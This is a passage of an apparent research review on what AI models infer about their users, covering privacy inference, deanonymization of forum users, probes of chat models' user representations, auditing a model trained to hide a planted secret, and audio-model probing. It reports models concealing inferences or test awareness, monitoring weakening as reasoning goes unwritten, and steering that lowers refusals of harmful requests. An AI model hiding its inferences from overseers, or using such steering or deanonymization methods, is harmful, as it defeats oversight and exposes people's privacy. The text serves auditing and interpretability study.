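The guess about medication is wrong more than half the time, but it is much more revealing. Users guessed to take the medication are ten times as likely to take it as a random user.

Some of Priva-See's guesses were based on little more than local base rates. The models inferred that one volunteer belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area do, and they inferred that another was Hispanic in the same way. Both volunteers confirmed the guesses, but the models would have guessed the same about their neighbours, whether or not it was true.

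### Faces, expressions and health

A model may decline to identify someone it could recognise in a photo, just as it may with a voice recording. In *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person it had already been shown appeared in another photo. When asked why, it cited safety rules, not a lack of ability. This is weak evidence, because a model has no reliable access to the reasons for its training. Testing GPT-4o on pairs of objects or pets would help, because if it could match those but always answered "Unknown" for people, it would probably be refusing.

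Scores on facial expressions suggest that some models give no usable answer. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on photos showing up to eight expressions. Averaged across the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 51% of the time and GPT-5 only 8%. Guessing at random or always giving the same answer would average 12.5%, so GPT-5 must often have refused or given an answer that the scoring did not recognise. Some models probably did the same in HearSay.

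In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models infer health, age, income, personality and other traits from photos. Their dataset has ten photos for each of 251 volunteers, who reported 12 traits about themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81.1 out of 100 on health status when given all ten photos and a detailed prompt. The score includes partial credit for near misses.

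The volunteers had also picked photos that subtly reflected their traits, and some substituted similar pictures from public sources. Someone who considers herself healthy might choose a photo of her running shoes. Most of the photos were indirect evidence like this, not portraits, so we can learn little from the result about whether a model can detect illness in a face.

### Many weak cues or one strong one

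In the same study, Claude's average score across all traits rose from 62.2 with five photos to 72.5 with seven and 79.7 with ten. More photos could help a model by giving it more slight hints to combine, or by making it more likely that a single photo reveals the answer.

The difference is easiest to see in terms of odds. Suppose that 1% of users have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a phone may contain several unrelated clues, each twice as likely to appear if its owner has the condition. Each clue then doubles the odds:

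odds after n clues = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

| Clues found | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

A single prescription label would also raise the probability to 91% if it were 1,000 times as likely to appear on the phone of someone with the condition as on the phone of someone without it. A benchmark that tests one item at a time would show whether a model can infer the condition from the label, but not whether it can do so from the ten weak clues. With any one of those clues alone, the condition is only 2% likely, so the best answer is "no". A model that answered "no" every time would seem unable to infer the condition, although it might do so correctly if given all ten clues together.

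Real clues are usually related, however. Ten photos from one skiing holiday are closer to one sign of wealth than to ten, and a model that counted them separately would be much too confident that the user is wealthy.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to trace which posts an inference depends on. Their system used GPT-4o to extract facts from each of a user's posts, link them in a network and cite the posts behind each guess. On the histories of 208 real Reddit users, it inferred age and sex correctly 84.6% of the time, typically citing about 3% of a user's posts. GPT-4o was right 51.9% of the time when it received only the cited posts, and 7.5% with the same number of random posts. The 7.5% is well below guessing, probably because the model often declined to answer.

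Deleting posts provides better evidence. Khan and colleagues took 30 users whose traits the system had inferred correctly, removed the posts it had cited and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% after they removed an equal number of random posts. The cited posts mattered, but the remaining posts were usually enough for the system to make the same inference. In one synthetic history, remarks about budgeting, part-time work and studying together led the system to infer a low income. Without the cited posts, it inferred a medium income.

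Combined details can also reveal who someone is, because a former employer or an unusual hobby may fit thousands of people, but only one of them fits the whole list of details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to find than most people, since they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles and were not trying to hide.

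Priva-See probably missed many inferences that require combining different types of data, because its models made guesses from each type separately and the final step selected from those guesses. Many of its most striking successes came from explicit calendar entries or contact names, which are strong cues on their own. To measure the effect of combining data, an evaluator could give a model each item separately, then all of them together, and count the traits it gets right only with the full set. Repeating the test without the most revealing item would show whether the weaker ones are enough.

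## What a chat model represents about its user

Priva-See and the earlier tests of writing asked models to state their guesses. A chat model may also make assumptions about its user while answering an ordinary question, and tailor the answer to them without mentioning them. Researchers call these assumptions a *user model*. Because the assumptions may never appear openly in the responses, researchers have looked for them in models' activations and tried to get models to reveal them indirectly.

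### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, ran the conversations through Llama, and trained linear probes to read each trait from Llama's activations.

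The team trained two sets of probes. The *reading probes* used the activations at the last word of an unfinished sentence added to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". The *control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's latest message. The reading probes' accuracy ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

Researchers can also use a linear probe to alter the model. The probe's weights define a direction, and adding that direction to the model's activations makes the probe more likely to classify the user as, for example, poor. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this while Llama answered questions. When a user asked how to get to Hawaii, Llama's original answer included both direct and connecting flights. After the team shifted the activations toward low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. A real user would have no reason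 to suspect that this answer depended on how wealthy she seemed.

The control probes were less accurate than the reading probes but better at changing the model's responses. The best direction for detecting a trait is therefore not necessarily the best for influencing the model's behavior.

The team also built a dashboard that showed the four traits beside the chat as the conversation went on, and let people change them. The nineteen people who tried it liked seeing the model's internal state, and it helped them notice biased answers.

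### Comparing the probes with the words alone

A classifier that never uses the chat model can do about as well as the reading probe. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained one on n-grams (short sequences of words or letters) from the same conversations. It was 98% accurate on age, the same as the reading probe, and 92% accurate on gender, compared with 94% for the probe. For all four traits, the reading probe's score was within the classifier's margin of error, and the control probe scored lower than the classifier.

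A chat model can infer things about its user only from the words in the conversation. A probe needs to show that the model has made such an inference. If the activations simply preserved the phrase "my husband and our grandchildren", a probe could predict age and gender fairly well even if the model had inferred neither.

Garg therefore compares each probe score with two others. The *floor* is the score that a simple description of the input, such as its n-grams, is enough to reach. The *ceiling* is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

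U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose an evaluator probes a model for whether users have children, and the probe is 80% accurate on two sets of conversations.

| Conversations | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users often mention their families | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Users never mention their families | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 83% |

The same score is weak evidence in the first row, where counting words works nearly as well, and strong evidence in the second.

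The headroom between floor and ceiling can disappear if users state the trait outright, which raises the floor, or if the conversation contains hardly any evidence of the trait, which lowers the ceiling. For example, a probe has almost no chance of showing that the model has inferred a user's age from a request for a pancake recipe.

In the dashboard study, the reading probe for gender has a U of (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or 25%, and the one for age has a U of zero. The 25% means very little because the two-point difference behind it is within the margin of error. Garg also had to set the ceiling, the best possible accuracy, to 1 because nobody knows its true value. If the ceiling for gender were 96%, the same two points would give a U of 50%.

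Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that Llama has a user model, because the conversations were written to reveal the traits. When a language model plays a 70-year-old, it tends to make the age obvious, so an n-gram classifier and a probe on a real user model would both score close to 100%.

A harder test is to train on one kind of text and test on another, so that familiar phrases help less. When Garg trained the n-gram classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama, its accuracy on the four traits fell to between 76% and 90%. A probe that stayed at 94% or more after the same change would be much better evidence of a user model.

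Another well-known probing result, Marks and Tegmark's report that language models represent whether a statement is true, has passed a similar test. Garg trained an n-gram classifier on statements comparing numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, where it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The published probes reached 97%, which gives a U of 94%.

A probe's score can drop on new data because the ceiling is lower. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the ceiling can be calculated exactly. On a different kind of data, a probe's score for one of the quantities involved fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom on both kinds of data (78% and 82%), so its lower score doesn't show that the network had stopped representing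 the quantity properly. Similarly, a probe for users' education might do worse on short messages only because they reveal less.

### What altering the activations adds

The n-gram classifier can match the probes' accuracy, but it can't explain the answer about Hawaii. Changing the activations changed what the model told the user, so the directions the probes found have some influence on the model's behaviour. This is better evidence for a user model than the accuracy scores.

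A direction that separates rich users from poor ones may partly represent money as a subject. Adding it to the model's activations could then bring cheaper or more expensive options into an answer, much as mentioning a yacht in the question might, even if the model represented nothing about the user. The change to the activations may also be larger than any that occurs in an ordinary conversation, in which case the result shows how the model can behave but not how it usually does.

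It would also be useful to subtract the direction that represents the user's wealth during ordinary conversations. If answers to rich and poor users became more alike, the model had probably been using that information. Kim and colleagues did something similar with X-rays. Probes could easily detect race, but removing it hardly affected diagnosis.

### A model trained to hide the user's gender

It is hard to judge methods for finding out what an ordinary chat model represents about its users, because nobody knows the correct answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the answer themselves. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to behave as if it knew the user's gender but deny knowing it. One version treated every user as a woman and another treated every user as a man.

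The model was trained mainly on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, for which a good answer depends on the user's gender. The answers always suited the same gender, but no example stated it. The team added examples in which the model resisted attempts to make it reveal the gender. The trained model had learned the gender and could use it. On new questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that fitted that gender about as often as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender.

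The team also mixed ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training data, because models trained only on a narrow set of examples can develop activations biased towards that material whatever the user asks. In an earlier draft without the unrelated data, this bias made the methods that read activations unrealistically effective on another of the team's models, which had learned to hide a secret word.

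A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then acted as auditor and predicted whether the planted gender was male or female. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the hardest test, the auditor started from an exchange in which someone had asked the audited model directly about the secret, and it had usually refused to reveal it. The team compared methods that use only the audited model's inputs and outputs with methods that read its activations.

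| Method | How it works | Auditor's success |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The evaluator writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and the model completes it | Over 90% |
| User persona sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | Over 90% |
| Logit lens | Software converts activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely | Better than the exchange alone, but below prefilling |
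| Sparse autoencoder | A second network splits the activations into features that people can label | Better than the exchange alone, but below prefilling |
| Noise in the activations, or more random sampling | The evaluator disturbs the model in the hope that it stops hiding the secret | Little improvement |
| Many-shot prompting | The prompt contains many examples of an assistant giving away secrets | Little improvement |

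The scores are averages over the female and male versions. A model that always completed the sentence with "female" would be right for one version and wrong for the other, so a bias towards one gender can't explain a score above 90%.

The sparse autoencoder produces far more features than an auditor can use, so the team ranked them by

score = average activation × ln(1 / d)

where d is the share of ordinary text in which the feature is active. A feature that is active in 1% of text has its activation multiplied by 4.6, and one that is active in half of all text by only 0.7. Common features, such as one for punctuation, therefore drop down the list.

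Reading the activations worked less well here partly because of the question. A model can refuse to discuss a secret without using it, so its activations at that moment may not contain the planted gender. When the team used ordinary questions whose answers depended on the gender, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder clearly helped the auditor in most cases. The same methods did not help when applied to the original model, which suggests they were detecting the planted fact. One related method sometimes produced words for both genders and misled the auditor.

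These results favour prompting over reading activations, but both methods were easier to use in this test than they would be in a real audit. The auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two answers to choose from. An evaluator of a commercial model would have to decide what to look for, and might not be able to write part of the model's answer. They might also be unable to have the model write the user's message, which Cywiński and colleagues class as non-standard access.

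The planted secret also differs from an ordinary inference about a user because the model learned during training that all its users had the same gender, and never had to work it out from what someone wrote. A conclusion that a model draws during a conversation may be represented more weakly, or mixed with other guesses. The team suggests that secrets that arise more naturally may be harder to find.

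### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies what models infer about users from real conversations. It defines a model's *belief* about a user as its answer to a multiple-choice question about that user, whether or not the answer is true, so the method doesn't require knowing who the users really are.

Their method produces a short list of numbers that summarises these beliefs. It uses two copies of one chat model, a teacher and a student, and leaves both unchanged:

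1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The team varies the wording and the order of the options, and averages the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.
2. The teacher reads the conversation. A matrix A compresses its activations h into 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. The student sees only the question, not the conversation. A second matrix, B, turns v back into a full-sized vector, and the team adds this to the student's activations.
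4. The team adjusts A and B until the student's answers match those from step 1.

The student can match those answers only if v contains the relevant information about the user. The team measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives "university" a probability of 80% after reading the conversation and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is

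0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

The team applied this to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using about 58,000 texts. Nearly half were real conversations with chatbots, and the rest were prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The 13 traits included gender, income, mood, trust in AI and whether the user's intentions were good.

Probes could recover the model's answers from the 128 numbers nearly as well as from the full activations, which were 32 times as large. The numbers also worked much better for changing the answers. On Llama 3.1, adding a direction based on v flipped 78% of the answers about the targeted trait, compared with 21% for a direction based on the full activations and 13% for a random one. Part of this advantage comes from the team training B, but not the full-activation method, to change answers to these same multiple-choice questions.

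The changes were not very precise either, since altering one trait also flipped 37% of the answers about the other traits. If a similar spillover occurred in the dashboard study, setting the user's status to low could have changed the answer about Hawaii partly by changing her apparent age or education. Holmov and colleagues do give examples of the changes affecting ordinary responses, including who the main character of a story was and which film the model recommended.

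The researchers also tested whether probes trained on stated traits work on real conversations. They trained the probes on simple requests with an added greeting and either a statement or a stereotypical hint about the user. The table gives macro F1.

| Model | Trained on added cues, tested on added cues | Trained on added cues, tested on natural text | Trained on natural text, tested on natural text |
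|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Near-perfect scores on artificial text therefore did not predict performance on natural text. This strengthens Garg's point about the dashboard study, which also used conversations generated by role-playing models. However, the comparison favours the probes trained on natural text, because the test treats the model's own beliefs as the correct answers, and those probes were trained to predict them.

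The scores of about 0.70 also need a baseline for comparison. Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained on random vectors, which contain no information about the conversation. An n-gram classifier might also predict many of the model's answers, especially if the model relies on obvious words.

The average of v over all the conversations described a default user: a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. The models' confidence was high only for the intentions. The default probably reflects who wrote the conversations, but it suggests how a model might represent someone who has revealed very little. A similar default may explain why Llama mistook some women for men in Zaman and Garimella's study.

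The three models also represent users in partly compatible ways. The team rotated one model's user vectors to line up with another's, then transferred vectors from the first model to the second. A transferred vector changed the second model's belief to match the first's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. A tool for reading one model's beliefs about users might therefore partly work on another.

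### Inferred intent and refusals

The most consequential result in that study concerns refusals. The position of v along the direction for the user's intent, from hostile to harmless, predicted whether Llama 3.1 would refuse a prompt with 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.94. On a set of harmful requests, adding the direction for good intentions lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 62% without changing the requests. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, and so did changing the user's gender.

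Holmov and colleagues conclude that the model refuses partly because of how it represents the user. That is plausible, but the direction may also represent the danger of the request, because the hostile users in the training data are mostly people making harmful requests. The directions for four traits (intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its mistakes and style of interaction) were also almost the same, with an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A detailed user model should distinguish a sceptical user from a malicious one, so directions this similar look more like a general warning signal.

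An evaluator could distinguish between the explanations by placing the same request after different conversations, some suggesting a malicious user and others a nurse or a worried parent. If the refusal rate and the direction changed together, there would be much stronger evidence that the model has a belief about the user.

If the team's explanation is right, refusal rates measured with one type of user may not apply to others. A model could refuse to guess a stranger's religion for a tester who seems hostile but comply for someone who seems friendly, without ever mentioning this judgement. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is but rarely mention it.

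### Turning activations into text

Probes and Belief Self-Distillation can find only traits the researcher chooses in advance. Newer tools produce text, so they might reveal an inference that nobody thought to look for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a vector of activations and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The Anthropic team applied the method to three Claude models and found that the descriptions included users' traits, such as gender or occupation, when the context gave evidence of them.

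The team used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't written this in its responses. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

The accuracy of a description is hard to check. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the training rewards reconstruction instead of directly rewarding true descriptions. A description could therefore contain a false statement and still help the reconstructor produce the right vector.

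The problem that Garg found with probes could be harder to solve when a verbaliser describes user traits, because the verbaliser is itself a language model and can reason, whereas a linear probe only adds up numbers. If the activations preserve only the words "my husband", the verbaliser might add that the user is probably a woman, even though the original model had not inferred this. To check a description, an evaluator could alter the activations to remove the supposed representation of the user's gender and see whether the model's answers change.

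Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, presents a tool whose output is easier to check. Given a direction, the tool generates texts that should strongly activate that direction. The evaluator can run each text through the original model and measure how closely its activations match the direction. With Qwen3.6-27B, the tool reproduced new activations better than searching a large collection of text or using a natural language autoencoder. It also generated texts that activated 89% of the held-out sparse autoencoder features.

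Someone still has to decide what the texts have in common. If a supposed direction for female users produces ten messages about pregnancy, it may represent pregnancy rather than gender. Messages on football, tax and gardening that all seem to come from women would be stronger evidence that it represents gender.

Other tools list single concepts instead of writing descriptions. The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate readout for each and gives little weight to groups with poor readouts. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

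Demand for such tools is growing because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from trying to explain models completely to methods that can help with safety within about 18 months.

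Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 post that tools for turning activations into text already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement concerns misbehaviour in general. Evaluators could use the models with a planted gender to measure the tools' reliability on users' traits directly. They could count how often a tool names the right gender for the female and male versions, and how often it names one for the original model, which has no planted gender.

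## Where vocal information goes inside audio models

An audio model that gets a speaker's age wrong may have lost the relevant information, or it may have it but not use it. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani tried to separate these cases with VoxParadox, a benchmark they present in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*. Its synthetic voices make false claims about themselves. For example, an elderly voice says it is a child, or several voices say only one person is speaking.

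VoxParadox has 200 multiple-choice questions for each of ten tasks. The tasks cover the speaker's age, gender and emotion, the intonation of a sentence, the number of speakers, which clips come from the same speaker, and changes in pitch, volume, speed and vocal range. The options include both the true answer and the one stated in the spoken words. The table gives percentages for six of the 12 models tested.

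| Model | Answers matching the voice | Answers matching the words |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 60.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.9 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 10.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.6 | 81.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 15.3 | 64.3 |

Random guessing would score about 27.5%, because gender has two options and the other tasks appear to have four. Only Audio Flamingo 2 beat that, because it scored 99% on gender. It averaged 23% on the other nine tasks.

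GPT-4o Audio scored well below chance, which mainly shows how strongly the words influence its answers. The team then played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, volume and timbre. GPT-4o Audio's score rose to 43.9% and Audio Flamingo 3's to 38.8%, so both models could evidently get more from the sound than their original answers suggested.

Some of the questions are hard for people too. In a check of 200 clips, human listeners gave the answer that matched the voice 81% of the time overall, but only 61% for emotion.

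### What the probes found

The team trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the right answer from the activations of a single layer in Audio Flamingo 3, and tested every second layer of the encoder and the language model. Across the tasks, the probes were much more accurate than the model's own answers. For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, probes on early or middle encoder layers did better than probes on the last one, which is normally the only encoder layer the language model receives. Probe accuracy often dropped again between the encoder and the language model. For matching speakers, probe accuracy rose in the deeper layers of the language model, but the model's own answers remained poor.

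For gender and emotion, a probe could have got these results from the words alone. Speakers who claim to be female always have male voices, so a probe could detect the word "female", predict "male" and always be right. The emotions came in two opposite pairs, happy with sad and angry with neutral, so the claimed emotion also reveals the real one. A baseline probe using only the transcript would have exposed this. The pitch task is safer, because the sentence "I am speaking at a high pitch" doesn't reveal the order in which the high, medium and low versions play.

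Better evidence comes from repeating the experiment on VoxCeleb2 recordings of real people, who don't make such claims about themselves. The probes again did much better than the model's answers on many tasks. However, the paper describes ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, not speaker-independent splits.

### Training a model to report more

Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani then built a component that gives the language model a mixture of five encoder layers, weighted according to the user's question. A question about pitch can therefore draw more on the middle layers. They also fine-tuned the language model on other audio questions, then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour right options over wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of VoxParadox answers that matched the voice.

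| Version | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| Two middle encoder layers added, language model unchanged | 19.8 | – |
| Language model fine-tuned, no mixture | 34.8 | 45.7 |
| Mixture and fine-tuned language model | 60.0 | 68.7 |
| The same with preference training | 65.2 | 72.3 |

The models reported more vocal information after the remedy. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so any vocal detail in the new answers must already have been in its layers. None of the training data came from VoxParadox. Scores also rose on a separate benchmark whose questions don't involve a conflict between the voice and the words, from 37.7% to 54.8% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 34.4% to 63.3% for Qwen2-Audio.

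The gains were uneven. Audio Flamingo 3 reached 100% on gender and 85.5% on pitch, but only 37% on matching speakers, where guessing gives about 25%. Access to more layers made little difference until the team trained the language model to use them. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled questions may teach a model new skills as well as help it use existing ones, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

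### Seven speaking styles from encoder to answer

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced speaking style through four open models. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles: happy, sad, confused, laughing, whispering, carefully enunciated and normal. They trained linear probes to identify the style from three speakers and tested them on the fourth, holding out each speaker in turn. Chance accuracy is 14.3%.

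One of the models, Whisper, was trained only to produce text, but its encoder still encoded style. Probe accuracy rose from about 50% at the first layer to 83% near the last. The table gives percentage accuracy for the other three models.

| Where measured | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| Entry to the language model | 79 | 81 | 57 |
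| Middle of the language model | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| Last layer | 79 | 74 | 60 |
| The model's own description of the tone | 20 | 54 | 23 |

A more flexible probe did no better than the linear one, so the linear probe is unlikely to have missed much. With only four speakers, it is unclear how well the scores would hold for other people.

The gap between the probes' results and the models' answers partly reflects the choice of labels. The probes learned the seven labels from examples, while the models described the tone in their own words and software searched the descriptions for keywords. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which suggests that it detected the low energy and slow pace but chose a different word. But labels can't explain why Qwen2-Audio identified whispering only 1.2% of the time, since the prompt listed "whispering" as an example. Qwen2.5-Omni identified it 94%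 of the time.

To measure how far the answers depended on the words, Koduru and colleagues calculated

word share = NMI(answer, words) / (NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style))

where NMI is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The word share was 98% for Qwen2-Audio, 84% for Chroma and 27% for Qwen2.5-Omni. These figures are too high, because there are hundreds of different sentences but only seven styles. When the team grouped the sentences into seven topics, the shares fell to 79%, 32% and 2%. The ranking stayed the same, but Chroma, which the paper calls content-driven, now seemed to depend more on style than on topic.

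Koduru and colleagues say Qwen2.5-Omni makes better use of the voice because it was trained to produce speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the two Qwen models also differ in age, training data and the component that connects the encoder to the language model. Qwen2.5-Omni also does not follow the voice in every test. It scored only 8% on VoxParadox, where the words make an explicit false claim.

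The team also tried a much smaller change than the VoxParadox remedy, retraining only the connecting component in Qwen2-Audio, about 5 million parameters, to preserve style and suppress the words. The word share stayed at 98%. They argue that style and words are too entangled for a linear component to separate. The VoxParadox results suggest another reason, which is that the language model itself was not trained to use the extra information.

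### How patching and blocking test for use

To test whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes, as in the dashboard study. In *activation patching*, they transfer activations from one run of the model to another:

1. Choose two recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence, one angry and one neutral.
2. Run the model on the angry recording and save its activations at one layer, at the position where it is about to answer.
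3. Run the model on the neutral recording, but replace the activations at that layer and position with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare how strongly the model favours "angry" with and without the replacement.

Suppose the log-odds of "angry" are −3 for the neutral recording, +1 for the angry one and 0 after the patch. The patch has moved the log-odds three of the four units between the two recordings, or 75% of the way. A patch from a second neutral recording should have almost no effect. If its effect is large, the change from the first patch probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the anger.

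In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged used patching on four open models. They tested whether the models could distinguish questions from statements, and one emotion from another, when the words were the same. In eight of 11 combinations of model and task, the correct category could be read from the late layers of the language model, with AUCs from 0.81 to 1.00. In seven combinations, the models relied less on the voice than on a written note describing it.

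Every patch shifted the answers in the expected direction, so the later layers do respond to this information. But the patches pushed answers towards one category in general instead of correcting only the clips that the model had got wrong, and a model that answers "angry" more often for every recording isn't better at detecting anger.

Some failures did happen because the encoder had not passed on the speaker's emotion, which no prompt could then recover. On one collection of emotional speech, a probe on the encoder of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, did worse than a probe on an untrained network.

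A readable direction in the activations can also be a poor way to control a model. In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) found directions for 80 requested speaking styles in GLM-4-Voice, which generates speech. A simple classifier identified the style 9.5% of the time, compared with 1.25% for guessing. But when the team added these directions to the activations to change how the model spoke, they worked about as well as random directions, so any improvement was not evidence that the style directions themselves were effective.

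### A false label in the prompt

*Attention knockout* blocks the flow of information instead of replacing it. In a language model, each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions through attention. A researcher can block attention from chosen positions to a particular phrase and see whether the model's answer changes.

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study false statements in the prompt. For example, the prompt described the speaker as an adult man when the voice was a woman's, and warned that the description might not match the audio. When the text and voice conflicted in this way, six open models followed the text 78% of the time on average.

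The team examined Qwen2-Audio most closely. From the audio alone, the model identified the speaker's gender 98.7% of the time, but when given a false claim about the speaker's gender, it followed the claim about 95% of the time. Linear probes tested on new speakers recovered gender perfectly from the 13th encoder layer onwards, including where the encoder's output enters the language model. This shows that the information reached the language model, but it doesn't show much about what Qwen2-Audio computed, because gender is easy to infer from pitch.

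To estimate which parts of the model mattered, Banerjee and colleagues used *attribution patching*, a faster approximation of activation patching:

estimated effect ≈ (activation in the other run − original activation) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the answer changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimated effect of the text was 18 times that of the audio.

The team tried to strengthen the audio by multiplying its activations by five, but the model still followed the text, and its accuracy on ordinary items fell from 100% to 10%. Copying later activations into earlier layers, a remedy other researchers had proposed, also failed. The team couldn't get this remedy to work even on the task it was designed for, so they drew no conclusion from that result.

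Blocking access to the false claim worked better. The table shows the percentage of times the model named the false label and the true label when it answered in its own words.

| Layers with the claim blocked | Emotion: false label | Emotion: true label | Gender: false label | Gender: true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Late | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Middle | 38 | 50 | 43 | 57 |
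| All | 18 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Blocking the middle layers raised accuracy on items where the claim was true and didn't lower accuracy when the model received only text, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model. But the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 38% runs from 21% to 57%.

In multiple-choice questions, blocking only the position where the model gives its answer had almost no effect, because information from the claim had already spread to the words of the question and the options, where the model could still use it. Banerjee and colleagues found that blocking every position after the claim raised multiple-choice accuracy from 0% to 53% for emotion and from 7% to 72% for gender. These results contradict their conclusion that blocking works only for free-form answers. However, blocking every position also lowered accuracy on emotion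 items with a true claim from 100% to 37%.

The knockout explains why the model fails, but an evaluator could recover the same information more easily by deleting the false claim from the prompt. This is a good reason to check whether a prompt already suggests an answer about the speaker.

### A model without an audio encoder

Unlike most audio models, Google's Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. It cuts the sound wave into 40-millisecond pieces and passes each through a single linear step into a 48-layer language model. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer, using 4,620 recordings of American English speakers reading sentences.

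The team kept the speakers in the training and test sets separate, except when predicting identity, because a probe can only identify speakers it was trained on. At every layer, they also trained a probe on shuffled labels to check that the real scores did not come from the probing method itself. Pitch scores in the table are the share of variation explained, and the scores for gender, dialect and speech sounds are macro F1.

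| Property | Simple baseline | Best layer | Best score | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speaker identity, accuracy | 0.2% | 6 | 99.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Gender | 0.41 | 8 | 0.998 | At least 0.95 | High |
| Dialect region | 0.03 | 10 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Speech sounds, 57 classes | 0.00 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

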